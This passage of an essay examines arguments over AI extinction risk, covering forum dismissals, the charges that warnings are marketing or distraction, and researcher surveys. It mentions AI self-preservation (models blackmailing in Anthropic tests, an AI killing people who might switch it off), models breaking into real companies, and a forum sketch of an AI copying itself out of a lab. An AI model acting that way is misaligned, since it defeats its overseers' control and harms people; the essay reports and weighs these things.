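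Programmers can also use a film to explain a technical point. LWN's *Human extinction from alignment problems* (2023) is a civil discussion among readers of a news site for Linux developers. One reader passed on a joke that the Terminator was never programmed to kill anyone and "just wanted clothes, boots and a motorcycle". The joke illustrates how a system may learn a different aim from the one its developers tried to teach it. Another reader doubted that this would be the crucial problem, because people would supply plenty of bad goals themselves.

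The comparison with religion sometimes comes with more substantive criticism. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, a long newsletter essay by Internet of Bugs, declares that no one should ever debate the people it calls doomers, on the grounds that they use vague words and then shift the meaning when someone challenges them. But the essay also makes several specific objections.

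The essay points out that Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence in two ways, as better than every human at almost every mental task and as smarter than humanity collectively. A machine could meet the first definition and fall well short of the second, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The essay also complains that no observation could refute the predictions. It cites *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress whose dates were moved back after publication. Forecasters should change their dates when they get new evidence. The complaint would be justified if they could not name any result that would make them give up the prediction, and it is reasonable to ask them for one.

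The essay's most ambitious objection relies on chaos theory. In a chaotic system such as the weather, differences too small to measure grow until long-range prediction fails. Human society is more complicated than the weather, the essay argues, so no machine could foresee how people would respond to an attack, and therefore none could be certain of winning. This is a good argument against the claim that a superintelligence would inevitably succeed, but a much weaker one against the claim that it might. People defending themselves could not predict the machine either. A chess program also beats people without knowing their next moves, by looking for positions that are strong against many replies. The real world has far more possible moves than chess and no fixed rules that both sides know, so the comparison does not prove that an attack would work.

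The essay also devotes several paragraphs to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who did not help create it. The writer admits that some people who fear AI do not believe any version of the basilisk. It may discredit those who take it seriously, but the extinction claim does not depend on it.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's best-known reply was that the work is premature. He told Splinter that he saw no more point in working to keep AI from becoming malicious than in "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and suffer terribly from crowding and pollution, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. He repeated the comparison in writing in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, adding, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google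 of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng used it again at a conference in March 2016, but admitted that intelligent killer robots might be possible some day.

Besides the joke, Ng gave a reason for thinking that human-level AI was far off. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had by then been trained on nearly all existing parallel text, much more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. He inferred that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

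That was a reasonable inference about the systems of 2015, but new algorithms need not take centuries to develop. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years later. Ng said he did not know whether dangerous AI was hundreds or thousands of years away.

In a Slashdot thread from January 2015, a programmer put the danger about a century away and compared worrying about it to worrying about the Sun burning out, since nobody could yet model an insect's brain. The programmer was replying to someone who also thought the threat was well over ten years off, but said it was not too early to encourage people to enter fields where they might think about it seriously. They disagreed about both the date and how long the preparation would take.

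Remoteness is a good reason to wait when the danger is reliably far off and the first warning signs would leave enough time to prepare. The death of the Sun meets both conditions. So does overpopulation on Mars, because people would first have to land there, build settlements and raise several generations, all in plain view. With AI, both conditions are in dispute. If systems could rapidly improve themselves, the warning might be short. Yampolskiy adds that safety methods may take longer to develop than superintelligence, in which case even a long wait would leave no time to spare.

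The date is also uncertain, so planning around a typical estimate may be a mistake. Suppose preparation takes 20 years, and someone expects superintelligence in 50 years but allows a 10 percent chance that it comes within 20. By their own estimate, waiting means a 10 percent chance of starting too late. They may still prefer to wait if early work would be useless, which was the more serious half of Ng's point. He said he did not know how to work productively on something so far away. Littman made a similar point that year with his comparison to airbags.

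### Asking for a mechanism

How AI would kill everyone is a good question, unless the people asking it have already decided to reject any answer. In the thread about the one-sentence extinction statement, one commenter complained that the statement was too vague to refute, and also said that none of the more detailed scenarios made sense. Another divided all worries about AI and malicious software into minor matters, such as getting past a spam filter, and apocalyptic stories that were "completely made up and usually impossible". Under that division, any new scenario would be classed as either minor or made up.

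On Hacker News, a commenter asked Anthropic's staff for a "plausible series of clearly linked steps" rather than something like a Vernor Vinge novel. The request was fair, because neither Coxon's posts nor Hubinger's described a route to extinction. Others suggested some. In one, an AI helps someone make a pandemic virus. In another, an AI pursues a harmless-sounding goal and kills people because they might switch it off. A long, courteous post on the same site argued that people who believe such stories underestimate how hard it is to make anything physical, and someone replied that destroying is generally easier than creating.

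Some of the sharpest objections appeared on SneerClub. One member imagined an AI trying to copy itself out of the laboratory that made it. It would have to email foreign companies about server space, and the laboratory's IT staff would ask why. If it rented computers from a cloud service, somebody would notice the bill, and a bank would probably want a physical address. The member thought an AI only slightly smarter than a person could overcome any one of these obstacles, but was wildly unlikely to overcome them all on the first attempt. This is a substantive objection because the member identified the steps that would fail and explained why. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 weaken part of it, because nobody stopped those models in time, but they do not show a model paying for servers or surviving a determined search.

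Users also argued over the burden of proof. According to the user defending him, Yudkowsky only had to show that disaster was possible, while his opponents had to show that it was impossible. A critic answered that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom above 98 percent and wanted governments to be willing to bomb data centres, so he needed much stronger evidence than someone who called the danger possible. The critic was right about Yudkowsky, but people who say only that the chance is large enough to study have less to prove.

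Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, makes a general argument, quoted by Yampolskiy, that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs, and a failure at any one of them would prevent the disaster. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the whole scenario has a chance of only about 33 percent. This calculation is correct for a single scenario, but if there were ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Real routes would not be independent, since many of them depend on the same failure to align the system, and nobody knows the individual probabilities. Still, refuting one scenario, such as the one in which an AI builds microscopic machines that destroy all life, does not refute the others.

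Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, have a better reason for frustration. Their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, but they could find "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that the AI safety community accepts, so they chose to answer the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. People who make a serious accusation should be able to state the argument for it. But the lack of an agreed text does not make every version of the argument wrong, and a critic who wants to reject them all has to look at more than one.

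A February 2023 thread on r/MachineLearning began after Yudkowsky claimed in a podcast interview that researchers had dismissed his views without seriously engaging with them. The person who started the thread had not found his arguments particularly rigorous but asked practitioners for their opinion. One practitioner was more worried about things that might happen sooner, such as semi-autonomous infantry drones, machine-gun-carrying robots in an invasion of Taiwan, and armies of bots spreading lies about politicians.

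In another branch of the discussion, two people discussed why Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was behaving strangely. One suspected that the behaviour came from optimising the model for its training objective. He said that overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely, should produce repetitive text, and proposed checking for it by asking the same question many times. He had not seen much repetition when he tried the original version. The other asked why such a well-optimised model was so bad at simple multi-step reasoning. The first replied that most of the failures in the news came from ordinary conversation, which was probably common in the model's training data. Neither settled the question, and one acknowledged that nobody could do so rigorously without access to the model's internal numbers.

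### Toxicity in Reddit's AI communities

The best measurement of hostility in arguments about AI comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 931,640 posts made in 25 Reddit communities between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one of these communities, which the study calls polarised, exist to support AI, oppose it or argue about it. The other four are large general forums, such as r/ChatGPT and r/singularity. The researchers then removed deleted, empty and very short posts, which left about 336,000.

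The researchers counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone would be likely to leave the discussion. Three of them labelled 766 posts by hand, then the team tested eight language models against those labels. The best model found 79 percent of the toxic posts, and 73 percent of the posts it flagged were toxic by the researchers' labels. They used that model to label the remaining posts.

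The model classed 30.0 percent of posts in the polarised communities as toxic, against 4.4 percent in the general ones. The rate was higher in communities that support AI than in those that oppose it (35.6 against 29.1 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. In communities that support AI, 67.2 percent of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose or criticise it. In communities that oppose AI, 46.5 percent attacked people who use or defend it. Most toxic posts in the general forums attacked AI systems and companies.

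These figures do not measure how people treat the extinction claim. The study has no category for it, and the opponents of AI whom people attacked include artists who object to the use of their pictures for training. The study also leaves out the comments beneath posts, where most of the dismissals quoted above appeared, and r/MachineLearning is not among its 25 communities. Its measure of toxicity would miss a polite refusal to consider the claim but include a good objection made rudely. No known study measures how often people in technical forums dismiss the extinction claim, so nobody can say whether these threads are typical.

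### Where the habit came from

Krueger used to assume that his colleagues had good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. AI had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they reproduced human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks, such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, although in his experience the researchers often did not know the arguments. He adds that people often dismiss the concern because no safe experiment could definitively show whether an AI system would kill everyone.

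This is one researcher's account of his own profession, but a practitioner in the r/MachineLearning thread remembered something similar. During the last "AI winter", when interest and funding collapsed after AI failed to deliver what had been promised, researchers relabelled their work "machine learning" because "AI was such a dirty word". As late as 2015, the practitioner said, anyone who mentioned AGI at the main conferences would get "side-eye". Researchers who had learned to avoid grand promises had reason to distrust grand warnings too, since both depend on AI becoming extremely powerful.

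In 2009, the field's professional association asked a panel of experts to review concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. The panel read earlier work on the intelligence explosion and was sceptical of it, and of any large-scale loss of control. Yampolskiy quotes its summary, which attributed the "radical views" to "futurists and science-fiction authors". The review took place before the advances in deep learning that changed Krueger's mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive.

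Yampolskiy also points to self-interest. He says that researchers whose careers and shares depend on AI would rather not believe it needs strict regulation, and that some people may resist the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of their own worth. These are debunking arguments, which try to discredit a belief by explaining why people hold it, without showing that it is false. SneerClub's members use the same kind of argument against Yudkowsky when they say that he has received millions of dollars to study the danger. Such motives are a reason to check someone's evidence more carefully, but they can't show whether AI is dangerous.

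The economist Robin Hanson places some of the responsibility for this dismissal on those who give the warning. He argues that small groups with surprising beliefs tend to develop their own language, which sceptical outsiders usually do not bother to learn. The outsiders then object that the belief is implausible in general, and the insiders complain that nobody has answered their specific arguments. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* cites Hanson's point and tries to avoid the problem by answering Yudkowsky's specific arguments in detail. Its writer works on alignment and knows the language, and still puts the chance of doom at around 5 percent.

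## The charges that the warnings are marketing or a distraction

SneerClub's members used a debunking argument against Yudkowsky, and Yampolskiy used one against researchers with shares in AI companies. After Coxon resigned, several writers made a similar argument against the AI companies, calling their warnings of extinction advertising. Some also complained that the warnings, whatever the motive, distract from harm that AI is already doing.

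A debunking argument can be a reason to trust someone's word less, but it doesn't weaken evidence that others can check. Suppose a builder tells a homeowner that a roof beam is rotten. She should discount his opinion because he would profit from the repair, but she can also push a screwdriver into the wood. If it sinks in, she has evidence of rot that doesn't depend on his motive.

Even if she cannot reach the beam, his motive does not make rot less likely than it was before he spoke. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why:

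odds of danger after a warning = odds before it × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger).

Suppose a reader begins with a 5 percent estimate that AI is seriously dangerous. If companies would warn 80 percent of the time when the danger was real and 20 percent of the time when it was not, a warning should raise that estimate to about 17 percent. If they would warn 80 percent of the time in both cases, because warnings are good marketing, the estimate should stay at 5 percent. The profit motive therefore doesn't show that the danger is zero.

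Price advises risk managers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless those motives affect the people's credibility. A financial interest does affect credibility, but this matters only to the extent that a claim rests on the speaker's word. Hubinger published no calculation for his 10 percent, so his readers have little except his word. Anthropic's experiments on blackmail are easier to check, since outsiders with access to the models can try to repeat them. The companies that the models attacked in the break-ins could examine their own computers.

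### The marketing charge

In steps, the charge is roughly this:

1. AI companies gain money, staff and influence when people think their products are extraordinarily powerful.
2. A warning that a product could kill everyone makes it seem extraordinarily powerful.
3. So the companies' warnings are insincere, or at least unreliable.

Few people would dispute the first step. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, defends the second. She writes that if AI could take over the world, people will infer that "it must be something amazing". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies this to investors, who may think that a machine able to destroy humanity deserves a massive share of society's resources.

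*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 column in The Straits Times, offers a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 because it was supposedly too dangerous to release. OpenAI later released the model, and the main result was more curiosity about the company. The columnist saw the same technique in Anthropic's decision to give only selected companies access to Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The column also cites research going back to the 1940s in which people found an argument more persuasive when the speaker admitted its weaknesses.

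But the columnist called Anthropic's evidence about Mythos "unsettling", and within months several developers' models had broken into real companies. A warning can help sell a model and still be accurate. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the milder claim that warnings can double as a pitch, which can be true even if no one is lying. The first two steps of the argument are about what warnings do for a company, so they cannot show that anyone is insincere.

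In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for *Prospect* in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball makes a better version of the charge, which does not assume the warnings are insincere. He argues that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men who make things nobody else can understand, and that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Politicians and journalists, who have few resources for criticising technical claims, assume that the people building AI must know best. Ball also objects to treating technical progress as a law of nature, because this hides that companies are choosing to build the systems they fear. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news.

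This is a serious criticism of how journalists covered Coxon and Hubinger, whose expertise covers only part of the extinction claim. But Ball's claim that the industry "imposed" the story of extinction is harder to defend, because Turing and Good voiced early versions of it long before today's AI companies existed. Ball knows that the idea is old, and says that the industry has capitalised on it. That may explain why the idea is so prominent now, but it doesn't make the arguments of Turing, Good and Bostrom any stronger or weaker.

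Newport also thinks the warnings are sincere, and he explains them by ideology. The systems that worry him are agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and carry it out. Ordinary coding agents do this safely every day. The dangerous ones have hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed and few limits on what they may do, and they run for days without supervision. Newport says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building these with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". Since he sees no commercial reason for them, he guesses that the companies' leaders hope such agents will bring about a superintelligence that either saves the world or destroys it.

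He gives no figures for the revenue, and some of these agents have a more ordinary explanation. A developer who wants to know how well a model can hack has to give it hacking tools and see what it does. Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests of that kind. Newport's account also conflicts with the marketing charge, at least in its simplest form. If the companies are pursuing dangerous agents against their commercial interest, profit doesn't explain the pursuit well, though it may still explain why they talk about it.

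### Testing the charge

If the warnings were insincere, people with nothing to sell should be less likely to give them. Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested, told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He has OpenAI shares, so he is less disinterested than that remark suggests, but his case is still evidence that at least one insider meant what he said.

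University researchers provide a better test of the marketing charge. Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal have warned about extinction without running an AI company. They may gain in other ways, since alarming predictions attract grants, readers and invitations. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, estimates in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people who warn of doom have raised perhaps a billion dollars. But the wish to sell chatbots cannot explain why researchers who don't sell them give the same warning.

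The charge that the warnings are marketing is also hard to reconcile with executives who play down the danger. If talk of extinction sold AI, Jensen Huang would have good reason to join in, because his company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train large models. In 2023 he compared AI to a microwave oven and said that he had never worried about it. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook answered "more hysterical". Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of AGI.

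A defender of the charge can reply that the warnings help some companies sell their products more than others. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so it gains more than Nvidia from persuading customers that carelessness could be fatal. This is plausible, but it narrows the charge from the AI industry to a few companies.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the most difficult case. In early 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was still speaking of existential risk in 2023, but that November he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 blog post on the coming age of intelligence did not mention extinction. His public statements don't show whether he used the fear while OpenAI needed support and dropped it once investors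 were eager to invest, or believed it and changed his mind.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, is more cautious in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), saying that for some people the warnings might be a marketing strategy "at least in part". She adds that executives with fortunes and bunkers may think they are safer than they are, and that most of the people bearing the risk have no say in the decisions. This would help explain how someone could sincerely fear a technology and keep building it.

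The evidence is against the warnings in general being a sales trick, but it does much less to show that sincere insiders are reliable. People who already think AI will be immensely powerful are more likely to join a company trying to build it, and their colleagues will then tend to agree with them. Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, recommends caution about trusting the industry's account, which is good advice about Hubinger's percentage.

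### Regulatory capture

Another version of the charge is that large AI companies spread fear so that governments will impose rules that those companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) lists favourable regulation among the benefits that technology companies get from talk of existential risk, and warns that academics may serve those companies' interests without meaning to.

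Readers argued about this in the comments on Newport's essay. One thought the biggest developers wanted to make it harder for others to compete. Someone replied that the cost of computing already kept most competitors out, so regulation would add little. The response to that was that anyone with enough money can buy chips, but a start-up would also need a specialised legal department to comply with rules about dangerous AI.

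The companies' record does not fit a simple version of the theory that they are trying to frighten legislators into regulating them. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies may still have wanted a different law. Some critics make the opposite accusation, that warnings about extinction help companies avoid regulation. A company could want strict rules for its rivals and loose ones for itself, but critics who make both accusations should say which rules they mean.

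Regulatory capture became a more practical worry in September 2026, when Altman and Elon Musk supported calls to slow AI development, as The Irish Times reported. If every company slowed down together, those already in front might keep their lead. Legislators would have good reason to ask who wrote the terms, who would have to stop, and who would check compliance. These concerns don't settle whether AI could cause extinction. Similarly, large drug companies can afford clinical trials more easily than small ones, but untested drugs are still dangerous.

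### The distraction charge

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes Bender saying that "AI bros scream ‘Look a monster!’" to distract people from data theft, energy use, the spread of bias and the pollution of public information. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, called the warnings a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. She questioned the credibility of anyone who moved quickly from praising AI to warning about it.

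Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn these complaints into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects on investment, executives, companies and politicians. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts people from the real harms AI causes today. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would detract from work on present harms.

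| Alleged effect | Objection by Swoboda and colleagues | What the objection leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | The success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear | Whether fear added to the investment |
| Executives dominate debates about policy and argue for self-regulation | They were already powerful, and many academics and politicians signed the 2023 statement too | Whether the warnings gave executives a better hearing |
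| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | OpenAI whistleblowers complained of agreements that kept staff from telling regulators about risks | Whether companies publicise some risks and conceal others |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk | What politicians would have done without the warnings |

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. Internet searches about AI ethics held steady or rose while concern about extinction grew, and organisations working on ethics continued to receive funding. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction charge is largely unsupported, but they allow that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from a model's training data may help with present harms but do little to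 prevent extinction.

One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A critic could use this to discredit the paper, but readers can check its arguments against the laws and figures it cites. The paper's weak point is its evidence. Steady funding for AI ethics shows that concern about extinction did not eliminate that funding, but a trend line cannot show whether it would have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction.

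### An experiment on distraction

An experiment can test whether the warnings distract people from AI's present harms, at least among members of the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiments between February and June 2024.

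The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and the fourth read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

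The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. In the first study they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. Concern about immediate harms should have fallen if the distraction charge were right about these readers. In the third study the increase was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

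One result did favour the charge. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the same correction. In the larger third study, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. People in all four groups of that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

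The title of the paper is a little stronger than its results. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas newspaper readers may see such stories for years. The participants could also rate every danger highly, but someone dividing a research budget cannot give every danger priority.

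People who make the distraction charge are often more concerned with institutions than with individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, someone would have to compare grants or parliamentary hearings before and after a surge of concern about extinction, and account for everything else that changed, including the release of ChatGPT.

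Lawmakers' time is limited in a way that public concern is not. On Bender's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, her guest Nathalie Maréchal regretted that Senator Bernie Sanders, an ally on workers' rights, had taken up the fear of a superintelligent AI. Time he spends on extinction leaves less for wages, though the same speech could deal with both. Britain's House of Lords has said that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords also accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

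### What critics of present harms get right

The case for dealing with present harms does not require the extinction claim to be false. People have already lost money to AI-enabled fraud, and some have had their faces put into pornography. Researchers can count such cases and look for ways to prevent more. Bender prioritises privacy, the environmental effects of data centres and the influence of chatbots on mental health, according to the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab.

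Some of those who study these harms also have a personal grievance. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* says that many struggled for years to get funding and attention, and that some lost their jobs for raising the alarm, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment. They then watched the press treat a hypothetical disaster as the most important thing about AI. This history makes their resentment easier to understand, but the resentment does not refute the extinction claim any more than a financial motive does.

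Price asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Some measures help with both, such as independent inspection of models or a duty to report serious incidents. But Price acknowledges that time and money are finite, and caring about both risks does not settle which project to fund when two compete for the same grant. That choice depends on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, and how much the work would reduce it. Calling one of the projects a distraction assumes that it is worth less.

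Marcus objects instead to the consequences of the warnings. He thinks some people at the companies really believe them, and he defends Coxon against those who called him an entry-level employee. But he argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI will kill everyone. He adds that the safety research the same people paid for has not produced a working solution to the central problem.

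Marcus offers little evidence that the warnings moved investors. Spending on generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is the more obvious cause. His objection is stronger when applied to founders. OpenAI began as an organisation concerned with AI safety, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic for similar reasons, so fear of dangerous AI helped create two of the companies now racing to build it. If Marcus is right, people who believe the extinction claim should worry more than anyone about how they publicise it.

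Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and considers self-regulation inadequate. Someone can reject the extinction claim and still want stricter laws than AI companies do.

### The motives of those who dismiss the danger

Companies with a dangerous product have usually found it more profitable to deny the danger. Swoboda and colleagues mention the tobacco and energy industries, which played down the risks of their products. The standard that critics apply to Anthropic would also make Huang's comparison with a microwave suspect, since restrictions on training large models would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

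In Zuckerberg's case, there is some direct evidence of motive. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg was concerned that politicians would come to see companies like Facebook as a threat. This is a reason to give less weight to his later remark about hysteria, but he could still be right that the fear is excessive.

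Independent critics have smaller interests of their own. Marcus writes a newsletter for which scepticism about AI is good material, Bender has a podcast about AI hype, and Véliz had recently published a book on prediction when she spoke to The Irish Times. It would be silly to dismiss them for this. Marcus, for example, complains that he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how a superintelligence would kill every human, and readers can judge the explanations for themselves, whatever he gains from his newsletter.

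## What AI researchers say when they are asked

Marcus and Hubinger each give only their own view, and anyone can find a distinguished researcher to quote on either side. A survey asks many researchers the same question, which leaves less room for selective quoting. But the wording of the question and the grouping of the answers can still determine the headline, as they did in 2016.

That year Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would arrive. Most chose "more than 25 years" and fewer chose "never". Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same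 magazine that experts were worried, and that Etzioni's own results did not show otherwise.

Etzioni asked when the fellows expected superintelligence, but not whether they feared it. A fellow who expected it in 2050 and dreaded it would have given the same answer as one who looked forward to it. Nearly all the fellows answered "more than 25 years" or "never", which put superintelligence at least a generation away, but a clear majority still expected it to arrive, whether within 25 years or later.

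*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports on an older survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, in which experts saw about one chance in three of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity. A bad outcome might fall far short of extinction, so this figure doesn't show how many of them feared extinction.

Etzioni also argued, in a 2018 *New York Times* article quoted in *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, that the people who shared Elon Musk's fears were philosophers, social scientists and writers. He said that among AI scientists, worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument", a claim that a survey could test.

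### Three recent surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It is not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), a 2026 article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, reports a larger survey from the summer of 2024. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a much smaller survey that also tested what the respondents knew about AI safety.

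| Survey | Researchers approached | Answers analysed | Response rate | What it asked about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | 19,874 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 1,580 | 10% | The probability of extinction or a comparable loss of human power |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 authors of papers on a preprint site | 4,260 | 7.6% or 4%, depending on the count | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
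| Field | 1,090 people, mostly authors from one leading conference | 111 | 10% | Agreement with nine statements, two of them about catastrophic risks |

O'Donovan and colleagues give their survey's response rate as 7.6 percent, counting the approximately 7,600 invited people who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts gives the rate as 4 percent because it counts only the 4,260 who finished the questionnaire, gave their consent and entered the analysis.

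AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the same question had been 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

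The question combines two outcomes, extinction and machines ruling over living humans, so someone who gives the first a 1 percent chance and the second a 9 percent chance should answer 10 percent. A respondent's answer is therefore the highest probability they could be giving to extinction alone. Reporters often left out the second outcome. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about the 2023 survey were all variations on a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

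AI Impacts tests its wording by giving different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. One version sets a limit of a hundred years. In 2023 the median answer to every version was either 5 or 10 percent, so the wording made fairly little difference.

Wording made a much larger difference when AI Impacts asked about dates. In the latest survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be 56 years later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts the gap in the 2023 survey at more than 69 years. Respondents who had worked out a forecast beforehand would hardly have differed this much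 between two wordings. Many were probably forming an opinion as they read the question, and they may have done the same with the question on extinction.

### One worry or one probability

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their main worry about AI in their own words and sorted the 3,718 replies into categories. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1 percent who named hype. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

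This result is compatible with the median of 10 percent, because a researcher may give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their greatest worry about their house, but most have fire insurance. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, while 46 percent were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

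The total also depends on how replies were categorized. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk (3.4 percent). Together these account for at most 8.4 percent of replies, since one reply could go into as many as three categories. That is close to the share for misinformation. Not everyone who worries about control is thinking of extinction, so the true figure for fear of extinction is somewhere between 3.4 and 8.4 percent.

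O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and for asking a question that conceals researchers' diversity and uncertainty. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The first criticism is fair when applied to the headlines. But their own conclusion, that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence, is stronger than a question about people's main worry can support. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 percent disagreed.

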